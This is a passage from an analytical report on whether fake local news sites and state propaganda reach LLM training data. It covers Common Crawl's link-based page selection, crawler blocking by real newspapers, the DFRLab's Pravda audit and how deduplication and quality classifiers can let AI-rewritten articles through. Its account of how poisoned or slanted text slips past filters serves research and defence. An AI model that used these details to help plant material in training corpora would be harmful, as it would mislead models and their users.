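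Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of the "tail", the rare material in the data, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly. This concession is the most important part of the paper for local news, because almost everything written about a particular county board belongs to that tail. A model could keep improving on average while its knowledge of small towns got worse, and a developer who watched only the average would not notice.

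The argument about false answers comes from *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), who declare no funding for the study and no competing interests. They think chatbots usually cite Kremlin-linked sites because of data voids, subjects that reliable sources cover poorly. The four chatbots in their own small test seldom cited such sites, which led them to doubt the grooming theory. They argue that a false claim reaches a user only if the user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards also fail. They fault NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Exaggerating the threat does harm, in their view, partly because Kremlin campaigns themselves overstate their influence to justify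 their budgets. They would rather see more support for journalism that fills the gaps.

This is more reassuring about Ukraine than about southern Illinois. News organisations worldwide cover the war, so a chatbot runs out of reliable sources only on obscure questions, but it can run out on almost any question about a county board. A data void also doesn't rule out manipulation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt it in Pravda's case, because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not other media cover the subject.

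The share also depends on what one counts. Graphite, a search-optimisation company, estimates that AI wrote about half of the English-language articles in its latest sample (reported in University of Technology Sydney [UTS], 2026). If that is roughly right, machine-written articles as a whole make up a sizeable part of the web's text, even though fake local news sites produce only a tiny part of it.

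AI developers would benefit if people accepted that the effect is small, because developers would then have less reason to pay for source ratings or news licences. Both sides may also be right, but about different models. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the practices of the leading laboratories, while the DFRLab is mainly concerned with developers who have less money and filter less.

### Real reporting is disappearing from the corpus

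Suppose a corpus contains 180 articles about a county from its newspaper and 20 from a fake site, so the fake site's share is 10%. If the newspaper starts to block crawlers and only 20 of its articles enter the corpus, that share rises to 50%, even though the fake site has published nothing new. This can happen without anyone planting propaganda, and a developer who looks only for propaganda will miss it.

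Publishers usually block crawlers with robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a site each crawler may visit, but compliance is voluntary. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, an audit by the Data Provenance Initiative, found that these restrictions multiplied within a year, above all on news sites, forums and social media. They concluded that if developers respect the restrictions, training data will become older and less representative. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. They fear a loop in which crawlers collect misinformation, models repeat it in new articles, and crawlers collect those too. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that politically neutral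 outlets also block crawlers more often than highly partisan ones, and warn that this may skew training data towards partisan content.

Some deceptive sites actively help crawlers. Pravda, for example, publishes a sitemap, a directory of its pages that makes the site easier to crawl. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues suggest that misinformation sites may lack the awareness or technical capacity to block crawlers. Whether or not the access is deliberate, it shifts the proportions of reliable and deceptive material that crawlers can collect.

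It is less clear that fake news will fill the space. Longpre and colleagues expected the mix to move towards the websites of organisations and online shops, which would leave a model with less information about a town but would not add false information. None of these studies covered fake local news sites as a separate group. Older crawls still contain the reporting that publishers now withhold, so the change should affect coverage of recent events most. Some publishers also let in the companies that pay them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti observed that The Washington Post and Le Monde, for instance, admit OpenAI's crawlers but turn others away. A small weekly is less likely to get such an offer, and a newspaper that has closed has no new reporting to license. The evidence that local papers are closing comes from the annual newspaper counts rather than the robots.txt studies. Longpre and colleagues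 predicted only that small publishers might leave the open web or move their work to closed platforms.

Publishers have a financial interest in this argument, because they can charge more for their journalism if models are worse without it. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity over the use of its work, Stelter reports. NewsGuard makes the same argument in its advertising. It says the companies behind the big models lost access to good journalism by refusing to pay for it, and it offers publishers half the revenue from its own chatbot. The academics have a smaller stake, because the restrictions also hamper university research, which Longpre and colleagues point out depends on the same archives.

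### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can check, starting with whether crawlers collect fake local news sites at all, and whether they collect more from them than from the real newspapers covering the same places. Researchers can also check whether the usual filters remove such pages, and how much genuine local reporting the filters remove with them. Anyone who expects a small effect is relying on those filters, on the low share of fake pages, or on both. The low share limits the effect only if the effect depends on the proportion of false pages in the whole corpus. If a fixed number of pages is enough to change a model's answers, or if the effect depends on their proportion among pages on the same subject, a bigger corpus gives little protection.

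Most of the template networks' stories are probably accurate, so it also matters whether true but slanted news can shift a model's politics. Some chatbots already repeat claims from deceptive sites, but this supports the DFRLab's conclusion only if they learned those claims in training rather than finding them through live search.

To keep machine-written articles out of training data, developers could try to recognise them by their text or, failing that, judge them by who published them. If either method works at a reasonable cost, developers can keep most of the contamination out. Neither would supply the reporting that publishers have withheld or that nobody was left to write.

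## Whether crawlers collect these sites

Nobody seems to have published a count of the fake local news sites in Common Crawl's archive. An audit of national propaganda sites found tens of thousands of pages from a single deceptive domain. How much of a fake local news site ends up in the archive depends on how Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, chooses pages.

### How Common Crawl chooses pages

CCBot works from a list of known addresses and cannot fetch them all. A crawler that follows every link it finds collects a lot of spam, so Common Crawl ranks domains by harmonic centrality. Baack describes this as a measure of how easily one can reach a domain through links from other domains. For a domain *x*, the score is

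*H*(*x*) = Σ 1/*d*(*y*, *x*)

where the sum runs over all other domains *y*, and *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. A domain with no path to *x* adds nothing.

Suppose a town's library, school and council all link to the local Gazette, and two more sites link only to the library. Three domains reach the Gazette in one step and two reach it in two steps, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 4. A new fake site scores 1 if its only link comes from a sister site that no other site links to.

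An operator can raise the scores by linking the sister sites to one another, but the gain is limited. In a group of 1,000 sites that all link to each other and get no links from outside, each scores 999. By contrast, a regional newspaper that 10 million domains can reach in two steps would score at least 5 million. If the newspaper linked to one of the fake sites, those domains could reach that site in three steps, and it would score at least 3.3 million.

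A journalist's exposé can accidentally lead crawlers to a fake site by linking to it. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler, CCBot, honours the "nofollow" tag, so an editor can add that tag to the link to avoid leading CCBot to the site.

For each crawl, Common Crawl adds points to the domain's score for pages it has never fetched or has not fetched recently. It then sets the threshold to get the number of pages it wants. The domain's score also limits how many of its pages the crawler may take. Common Crawl's *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2025) reports 2.29 billion pages from 36.8 million domains, an average of about 62 per domain. Common Crawl's map of links for that autumn contained 100.7 million domains, so most of those domains contributed nothing to the November crawl.

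The limits affect prominent sites too. In *Incomplete crawl of a specific website?*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, an engineer explained that the December 2019 crawl held 128,000 pages from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, about a tenth of what Bing and Google listed. A new local news site with few links would probably appear in only some crawls, with a handful of pages each time. But those pages accumulate from crawl to crawl, and most of the template networks' sites have been online for years.

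Sitemaps and feeds help the crawler find pages that few other pages link to. In August 2019, Common Crawl drew on a billion addresses sampled from 20 million sitemaps and RSS or Atom feeds. Most of the Timpone-linked outlets have such feeds. However, in a mailing-list reply to *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (Behrendt, 2022), Greg Lindahl, now Common Crawl's chief technology officer, wrote that the crawler takes only a percentage of sitemap links, and only for "important" domains. If this rule still holds, a new fake site gains little from a sitemap until its domain ranks high enough to count as important.

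CCBot also obeys robots.txt, but a site can block crawlers even if its operator never wrote such a file. *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (Burns, 2026), a Common Crawl guide to making websites visible to AI models, warns that some security and content-delivery services now silently block AI crawlers by default. The operator of a fake newspaper may therefore be keeping it out of the archive without knowing it.

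Finally, CCBot does not run JavaScript, the code that many modern sites use to load their text after the page opens in a browser, so it saves pages from those sites without the article text. An operator who has an AI assistant build a local news site in 15 minutes could end up with a site that loads its text this way or one that doesn't, and human visitors would not notice the difference.

### What the DFRLab found in the archive

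The DFRLab's April 2026 audit is the main evidence that deceptive news sites have entered Common Crawl. It covered Russian and Chinese influence operations but did not examine fake local news sites as a group.

In November 2024, Common Crawl's archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site. A year later it held roughly 40,000, although the site was publishing articles even faster than Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, was copying them. The DFRLab thinks CCBot had probably started ranking the domain higher, and it also points to the site's robots.txt and sitemap as possible factors in the increase.

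If all 40,000 copies came from a single crawl of about two billion pages, the site would account for 20 pages per million. That probably overstates its share, because the 40,000 appears to be a total across all crawls. A year of monthly crawls contains 25 to 30 billion page copies, many of them repeats, so the site would account for between one and two copies per million. At either rate, the site has hardly changed the make-up of the archive.

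The ratio does not show how much of the material on a given subject comes from Pravda. A fake town newspaper's 200 pages would make up about one in ten million of a crawl's pages, but they could outnumber the genuine pages about the town council. The ratio also leaves out Pravda's sites in other languages and any copies of its articles on other domains.

Spread evenly over 12 crawls, 40,000 pages from one domain comes to more than 3,300 per crawl, over 50 times the average for a domain in November 2025. Common Crawl's ranking therefore does not reliably keep out a deceptive site that publishes heavily. The DFRLab says this much propaganda "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but a count of archived pages cannot establish that.

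Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media through their own news sites, had much less success. CCBot had visited many of the sites, but they loaded their articles with JavaScript, and the DFRLab found no article text in any of the stored pages it checked. The sites' paid press releases did not depend on JavaScript, so the text of those releases was in the archive.

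The DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without fine-tuning, had been trained on archived text. The researchers gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text.

| Source | In Common Crawl | Llama's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| RT article from January 2023 on supposed American biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost word for word |
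| Press release from the Chinese broadcaster CGTN about an Iraq War documentary | Text stored | Almost word for word |
| Glassbridge news articles | Empty shells in the pages checked | No match |
| RRN, a site of the Russian Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No match |
| Pravda's English-language site | About 40,000 pages, nearly all added after November 2024 | Not tested, because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 |

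The DFRLab concludes from the RRN result that a page in Common Crawl is not necessarily used to train a model. That is true, since developers filter the archive, but the RRN result is weak evidence for it. Models mostly reproduce text that appears many times in their training data, so Llama could have been trained on RRN's pages and still failed to reproduce them.

The successful completions show that some state propaganda got through Meta's filters, but they do not prove that the completed text came through Common Crawl. Other sites may have copied the RT article, and companies issue press releases so that others will reprint them.

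A template story that appears on 850 local-looking domains is more like the press release than an RRN page, so a model is more likely to memorise it unless deduplication removes the copies first. A completion test would probably find no trace of an article that appears only once, on one fake local site, even if the model had learned from it.

### Which news sites turn crawlers away

In May 2025, 60.0% of reputable news sites used their robots.txt file to ask at least one AI crawler not to visit any of their pages, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues started with 3,369 reputable sites and 710 misinformation sites from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets' accuracy and political leaning, and calculated the percentages for those with a working robots.txt file. CCBot is the most important crawler here because, according to Search Engine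 Journal, anyone can train on the pages it saves, while OpenAI's GPTBot collects pages only for OpenAI. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites disallowed CCBot, up from 4.8% and 1.0% in September 2023.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar gap in late summer 2025, using the same ratings but a different selection of 3,668 outlets. Of the outlets with high factual accuracy, 55.4% barred GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed accuracy and 3.7% of those with low accuracy.

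These figures cover only the rules in robots.txt files, and some sites also block crawlers whatever those rules say. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting each homepage under the names of two crawlers associated with Anthropic. Requests as ClaudeBot got no page from 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. For Anthropic-AI, the shares were 18.0% and 10.2%. Default security settings could explain why so many misinformation sites block crawlers that their robots.txt files allow. The researchers did not run this test for CCBot, so the robots.txt figures may exaggerate the difference between how much Common Crawl can collect from reputable sites and from misinformation sites.

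If fake local sites rarely block crawlers, they will make up a larger share of the news pages that crawlers can collect than of those published. Suppose fake sites publish 10% of the news pages about a region and real newspapers publish 90%. If CCBot can visit 96.9% of the fake pages and 51.7% of the real ones, about 17% of the pages it can collect will be fake. This estimate assumes that the sites that block CCBot are of average size and that fake local sites behave like misinformation sites in general, which nobody has checked. It also leaves out the link ranking, which probably favours established newspapers over new imitations.

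The average is a poor guide to a single county, where the result depends on whether the only newspaper blocks CCBot. Some local publishers block AI crawlers thoroughly. The three most restrictive sites in Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' study belong to regional newspapers, two in Arkansas and one in Chattanooga, Tennessee. Each blocks 54 AI crawlers, which suggests they share a policy.

Very small newspapers may block AI crawlers less often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 25.2% of the thousand most visited websites of all kinds barred GPTBot, compared with 10.6% of the top million. A county weekly may not be in the top million.

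The mix of sites in crawled data appears to have changed already. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, and found that the share of tokens from highly accurate news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. They do not claim that blocking caused the fall. Their figures for partisan websites are less useful because they report a 12% rise in those sites' share between 2020 and 2025 in one passage, but rises of 44% and 55% between the periods before and after 2023 in another.

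Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what such losses do to a model. They took FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, and removed every document from sites whose robots.txt files barred AI crawlers in January 2025, even where the sites had allowed the original crawl. This cut 8% of the tokens, lowering the proportion of news articles and raising that of personal blogs. Models with 1.5 billion weights averaged 42.5 on ten general benchmarks when trained on the full version and 42.8 when trained on the reduced one. When the researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers, the average was 42.6.

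This suggests that a model can train on far less journalism without becoming noticeably less capable, though none of the benchmarks included questions about county boards. Fan and colleagues think the facts survived because other websites had republished them. But the model trained on the reduced corpus did worse on questions that contained deliberately falsified facts, and the researchers suspect the missing newspaper articles were part of the reason.

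Hundreds of sites repeat a report about the president, but the only other site to carry a local story, such as one about a drainage contract, may be one that had AI rewrite it. If the newspaper blocks CCBot in that case, the crawl leaves out the newspaper's version but includes the copy, with the fake site's name and any mistakes the software added.

### How much of the new text AI has written

About half of new English-language articles in Common Crawl are mainly AI-generated, according to Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. The share reached 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It has stayed close to 50% since early 2025 and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) described the growth as stalled.

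Graphite drew 55,400 web addresses at random from Common Crawl. It limited the sample to English pages of at least 100 words, published between January 2020 and March 2026. Each page also had to carry the hidden label that identifies it to search engines as an article, and Graphite's own classifier had to classify it as an article or a list.

Graphite's sample is better evidence of what crawlers collect than of the claim in Graphite's title. Common Crawl chooses pages partly by links, and nearly half of reputable news sites block its crawler, so the sample probably contains too little professional journalism to represent the whole web. The archive also holds older articles, shop pages, forums and much else, so the result does not mean that AI wrote half of it. Graphite did not separate local news from other subjects, so we cannot tell from its figure how many of the articles came from fake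 local news sites.

Three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks, classified the articles, and Graphite averaged their results. To measure false alarms, Graphite ran the detectors on 15,700 articles published before ChatGPT's release, almost all of which people must have written. The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of them. To measure how often the detectors missed machine-written articles, Graphite had GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 write 2,000 articles each. Each detector missed less than 2% on average, although Copyleaks missed 4.9% of Gemini's articles.

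Errors of that size would not change the overall result, but the test articles differ from much of what fake local news sites publish. The models wrote them from 100-word summaries, while sites like the South Florida Standard give AI a complete article to reword, which may preserve more of the original writer's phrasing. Graphite did not measure accuracy on reworded articles, AI drafts that a person had edited, or the output of other models. It also did not look for older automation, so a Metric Media article that puts a new petrol price into a fixed sentence may count as human writing if it is long enough to enter the sample.

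In a separate study, Graphite found that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Yet they made up half the Common Crawl sample, so poor visibility in search does not keep a site's text out of the archive.

### How to count the local sites

A researcher could settle much of this with existing data. NELA-PS, the collection of pink slime articles, covers 1,093 outlets, and its makers compared them with 313 real local outlets. Anyone with both lists of domains can look them up in Common Crawl's URL index, which has a row for every page in a crawl. According to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the index gives each page's host, language, fetch status and the location of its stored text. A researcher can query the index from a laptop without downloading the pages.

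The audit should cover every crawl since 2019. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that rarely change, so the latest crawl can contain only a small part of what it has collected from a site. An abandoned pink slime site might seem to be missing although earlier crawls hold thousands of its articles. The audit should also count each address only once and open a sample of the stored pages, since the Glassbridge sites looked well represented until the DFRLab checked them for text.

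NELA-PS would allow a better measurement than the DFRLab could make for Pravda. Its makers believe they saved nearly everything the outlets published over almost three years, so matching those articles with the index would show what fraction CCBot collected. The same calculation for the 313 real outlets would show whether CCBot collects a larger share of the articles on fake sites than on real ones.

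If a single crawl collected the average of 62 pages from each of the 1,093 domains, it would contain about 68,000 of their pages, or 30 of every million pages in the crawl. The true number is probably lower, because a few very large sites raise the average. The domain lookup tool in Common Crawl's *Web Graph Statistics Gets a Proper Upgrade* (2026) shows how a site's harmonic centrality has changed over time, so the researcher could use it to test whether links explain the difference. Saved robots.txt files would show which of the real newspapers had blocked the crawler, and when.

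For local knowledge, the balance of fake and real pages in each county matters most, and national totals would still not show it. The researcher should assign the outlets to counties, add any real newspapers missing from the 313, and compare the page counts in each county. A county with 50 fake pages and none from its newspaper deserves more attention than one with 5,000 fake pages and 5,000 real ones.

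The next step would be to look for the collected pages in a released training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) did this for Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. Common Crawl had saved 53 pages from one such maze in 2025, and one of them was also in FineWeb, with a timestamp that matched to the second.

An audit based on NELA-PS would mainly cover the older template networks. An audit of AI-written sites would need NewsGuard's list or a new one, and would have to include sites that have since closed. Outsiders could not run either audit on the private crawls of companies such as OpenAI, because these companies do not publish an index of what they collect.

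## Whether the usual filters remove them

Developers designed the usual filters to remove pornography, gibberish, menus and repeated text. A fake local news article is normally clean prose about an ordinary subject, so most of these filters let it through. Deduplication is the main exception, and it works far better on the older template stories than on articles that AI has rewritten.

Two hypothetical articles illustrate the difference. The first is a template story about crime statistics that appears on 850 local-looking sites, roughly the number of domains on which CJR reported finding the same automated story. The second begins as a real newspaper report about a town council approving a drainage contract. A fake local news site has AI rewrite the report, then publishes it under a made-up byline.

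The best-documented pipelines, or sequences of filters, date from before 2025 and are now partly out of date. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes the FineWeb pipeline and summarises two older ones, for Google's C4 and for RefinedWeb, the corpus used to train the Falcon models. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces the DCLM corpus, and *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus from the chip company Nvidia.

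| Corpus | Year | Removal of repeated text | Quality classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | Repeated spans of three lines | None |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | Near-duplicate pages and identical passages | None |
| FineWeb | 2024 | Near-duplicate pages within each crawl | None, but the smaller FineWeb-Edu adds one |
| DCLM | 2024 | Near-duplicate pages within separate portions of the data | One |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | Near-duplicate pages across all crawls, and identical passages | Three, of which the highest score counts |

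Their successors are still in use. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a new model whose English web text comes mainly from a later version of Nemotron-CC, with text in other languages added from FineWeb2.

### Addresses, language and layout

The first filter compares a page's address with a blocklist. FineWeb's list covers adult sites. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a newer model, reports blocking "known malicious domains" in crawls up to October 2025. Neither category covers fake newspapers, so both articles pass. A developer could block fake newspapers as easily as adult sites, but somebody would first have to find them and keep the list up to date.

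The next filter is a small program that estimates which language a page is in. FineWeb keeps a page if its score for English is at least 0.65, and Nemotron-CC sets the threshold at 0.3. Both articles pass this filter too. In an English-language corpus, it removes much of what the Pravda network publishes, because many of the network's sites are in other languages. It doesn't remove fake American newspapers, which are in English, so a low count of Pravda pages in an English corpus is weak evidence of how many pages from those newspapers got in.

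The next filters check the form of the text, such as its word count and repetition. Many come from MassiveText, the corpus behind DeepMind's Gopher model. MassiveText requires at least 50 words, so the average pink slime article in NELA-PS, at 134 words, is long enough. FineWeb adds three rules. It drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if 10% or more of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if 67% or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

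The crime story could fail these rules if the template lists burglaries and thefts on separate short lines, but it passes if the template puts the same figures into sentences. The council story has ordinary paragraphs and passes easily.

Penedo and colleagues found their thresholds by comparing two versions of a 2013 crawl. The worse version contained more adverts, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted text. They then tested the most promising rules by training small models and comparing the models' scores. This method is sensible for finding junk from 2013, when few junk pages read like competent news reports.

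C4's rules are cruder. They delete lines that do not end in punctuation and drop any page that contains the dummy text "lorem ipsum" or a curly bracket, a common sign of computer code. The bracket rule would also remove a template story with an unfilled blank such as {town}. C4 also drops any page that contains a word from a list of "bad words". Such a list can remove a court report or a count of reported rapes along with pornography, whether the newspaper is real or fake.

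In early 2024, Baack called the filtering behind the popular versions of Common Crawl simplistic. He found that it often focused on removing pornography and boilerplate and left many other kinds of problematic content untouched. His description still fits this part of the process.

### Repeated text

The simplest kind of deduplication computes a short code, called a hash, from the text of each page. Identical texts have identical codes, so the program can keep one and delete the rest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that this step alone reduced 245 billion crawled pages to 97 billion. If the crime story is the same on all 850 sites, only one copy remains, but if each version has a different town or figure, the codes differ and all 850 stay.

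A method called MinHash finds such near-duplicates. FineWeb's version divides each article into overlapping five-word sequences. It then uses 112 hash functions to turn every sequence into numbers, and records the smallest number each function produces for the article. For any one function, the chance that two articles have the same smallest number is *s*, the share of their combined sequences that appears in both.

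The program sorts the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight. Two articles match if all eight numbers agree in at least one group, which happens with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

Two articles with a similarity of *s* = 0.75 have a 77% probability of matching, and at *s* = 0.85 the probability is 98.8%. Articles that match, directly or through a third article, form a cluster. FineWeb keeps one randomly chosen article from each cluster.

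Suppose the crime story has 134 words, and therefore 130 runs of five words. A changed word alters the five runs that contain it. If two versions differ in only three words, spaced well apart, they share 115 of their 145 distinct runs, so *s* is about 0.79 and *P* is about 91%. Because a version needs to match only one other member to join the cluster, almost all 850 would join it, and only one copy from the cluster would stay in the corpus.

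More versions survive if the template has more blanks. If it names the town several times and gives several local figures, ten words might change, which lowers *s* to 0.44 and *P* to about 2%. A version can join the cluster only if all eight numbers in at least one group come from wording it shares with the others. About a quarter of the versions would meet that condition by chance, so more than 600 of the 850 would stay in the corpus.

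In practice the filter catches much of this material. Shahriar and colleagues removed 76% of a sample of pink slime articles as near-duplicates. But the result depends on which pages a developer compares. FineWeb compares pages only with others from the same crawl, so a copy of the crime story can survive from each crawl that captured it. Most of the template sites have been online for years, so many crawls could have captured their stories.

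Penedo and colleagues made this choice because they had first removed duplicates across all 96 crawls, and the models they trained on the result hardly improved. In the 2013 crawl, the 10% of the text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed. Good pages often stay online for years and appear in many crawls, so removing duplicates across all crawls deletes many good copies and leaves junk that appeared only once. Su and colleagues did remove near-duplicates across all crawls, and they report that about 80% of the text in both DCLM and FineWeb-Edu consists of near-duplicates.

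The rewritten council story is much harder to catch. Suppose the newspaper's report and the AI version each have 400 words and share about 40 runs, which come from a quotation from the mayor and some official names. Then *s* is about 0.05, and the chance of a match is about one in a billion. Even a lighter rewrite that kept half of the original runs would match only about 0.2% of the time. RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC have an extra step that looks for identical passages. It might cut the mayor's quotation from one of the articles if it is long enough, but it would leave the rest of the text.

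Deduplication can lower the share of real articles. If five newspapers in a chain print the same council report and five fake sites each publish a differently worded AI version, half of the ten articles are real. After deduplication, one real article and five AI versions remain.

### What quality classifiers score highly

Of the usual filters, quality classifiers come closest to judging a page's content, but they rely mostly on vocabulary and style. Some of the examples of good text they are trained on were generated by AI.

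The DCLM classifier was trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from two kinds of text, which *Gaperon* (2025) describes as instructions generated by a language model and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. A page therefore scores well if its words resemble those of a chatbot's reply or a friendly explanation. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a corpus built with this classifier and a second one trained partly on synthetic text and partly on pages that a model had rated as educational.

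This makes it plausible that fluent machine-written news scores higher than it deserves. It does not prove it, because instructions for solving a maths problem share little vocabulary with a report on a council meeting.

To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to predict these ratings, applied it to all of FineWeb and kept only pages that scored at least 3, which removed 92% of the text. This filtering raised the share of pages about education and about history, culture and politics, and lowered the share about business, entertainment and places. A report on a drainage contract would probably score below 3 whether a journalist or a program wrote it. FineWeb-Edu may therefore contain few fake local articles, but it probably contains little real local news either.

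Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether machine rewriting raises these scores. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. Three classifiers of the FineWeb-Edu type all gave the rewritten pages higher scores on average. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of the pages moved from below the threshold to above it. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the average score rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

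The ratings used to train the classifiers may be partly at fault. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages by the same criteria, and the human scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the model's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

The size of the effect could differ for the council story, because a fake newspaper imitates news rather than an encyclopaedia. But the experiment shows that a page can get past the filter without containing any new information. Mistakes also don't have to show in the wording. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found errors in 68% of 322 documents from a tool that generates faulty text and code to poison training data, although the documents looked normal.

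Nemotron-CC combines DCLM's classifier with two others based on models' ratings and uses the highest of the three scores, so a page needs to score well on only one. High-scoring pages also skip the filters for length, symbols and repetition, because Su and colleagues found that these filters removed 18% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as good.

An article with a low score can still end up in Nemotron-CC. Su and colleagues had a language model rewrite the low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia to reduce noise and errors, which turned about 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. The model also turned 451 billion tokens of high-scoring text into 1.5 trillion new tokens of summaries, lists of facts, questions with answers, and other versions.

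This could multiply a mistake. Suppose the council story gets a high score but gives the wrong price for the drainage contract. The model was prompted to preserve facts and figures and had no independent record of the contract, so the wrong price could appear in the article, a summary, a list of facts and the answer to a question. The model might also drop the invented byline, one of the few clues to where the price came from.

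### How real small-town writing scores

Filters can also shift the balance toward fake sites by removing real local writing. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, studied this with an older kind of filter. For GPT-3, OpenAI had used a classifier that scored pages by their similarity to Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. OpenAI did not release it, so the researchers built a copy from the published description.

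They ran the copy on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, though each factor had a modest effect. With the other factors held constant, newspapers in a wholly urban county scored an estimated 7 points or so higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those in a wholly rural one, and a doubling of local house prices added 1 point. Together, the factors they measured explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

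Subject and style mattered more. In a sample of student opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by about 9.

The results from Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the crime story, one of the two invented articles, would lose points for being short, although they tested school newspapers rather than small-town weeklies or fake newspapers. If length had the same effect for news, an article of 134 words would score about 17 points below one of 517 words, the average at the real outlets in Horne and Gruppi's comparison. This kind of filter should therefore work reasonably well against template stories.

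A classifier offers less protection against the AI-written council story. AI can write at any length in the impersonal style of a large newspaper, while the editor of a real weekly may write "we" and discuss the church supper. The classifier could therefore score the fake article higher than the real one. A researcher could check this by running current classifiers on NELA-PS, articles from the 313 real outlets and a sample of AI-rewritten articles.

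Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores of about 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record of accuracy and 7,700 from outlets with a poor one, and found no significant difference. GPT-3's filter is now outdated, and classifiers trained on models' ratings may behave differently. But these classifiers also predict a rating from the text alone, and a well-written false report looks much like a true one.

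### Pravda pages in Nemotron's best text

Brandizzi found that pages from what he identified as Pravda domains were more common in the high-quality part of Nvidia's filtered Nemotron corpus (30 per million, or 21,998 pages) than in the low-quality part (2 per million, or 6,920 pages). He suggests that even sophisticated filters may struggle to recognise subtle propaganda.

There is good reason to doubt that most of these pages were propaganda. Brandizzi used a list of 306 domains he associated with the network and also counted their pages in Common Crawl itself. Those counts begin in 2013, years before the network existed, and had already reached 879,992 pages for 2020, so many of the pages must come from other sites.

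Ukrainian and Slovak each made up 34% of the pages, which suggests that some may have come from genuine newspapers. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and Ukraine and Slovakia each have a newspaper with the word in its name, the independent Ukrainska Pravda and Slovakia's Pravda. If Brandizzi's list included their domains, he counted ordinary journalism as contamination.

Brandizzi says the domains sometimes host legitimate news. When he compared the texts with typical propaganda phrases, he classed only 2.68% of the pages as hardcore propaganda. If the same share applied to Nemotron's high-quality part, fewer than 600 of the 21,998 pages would be hardcore propaganda, or about 0.8 per million.

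Even that conversion is uncertain. Brandizzi left English pages out of his analysis of Common Crawl to save computing time, but Nemotron-CC, as Su and colleagues describe it, keeps only English text. He therefore had not examined the content of pages like those he found in Nemotron.

The dates are also a problem. The version Su and colleagues describe ends with a crawl from summer 2024. According to the DFRLab, Common Crawl still held only 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024. If Brandizzi used that version, nearly all of the 21,998 pages must have come from other domains on his list.

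The gap between 30 and 2 per million may still be informative. Classifiers that give high scores to well-written news would produce such a gap whether the news was genuine or not. So the audit is consistent with Gururangan and colleagues' finding about accuracy, but it does not show that the filters let through a large amount of Pravda's propaganda. It also does not show anything directly about fake local newspapers, which were not on the list.

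### What the newest corpora changed

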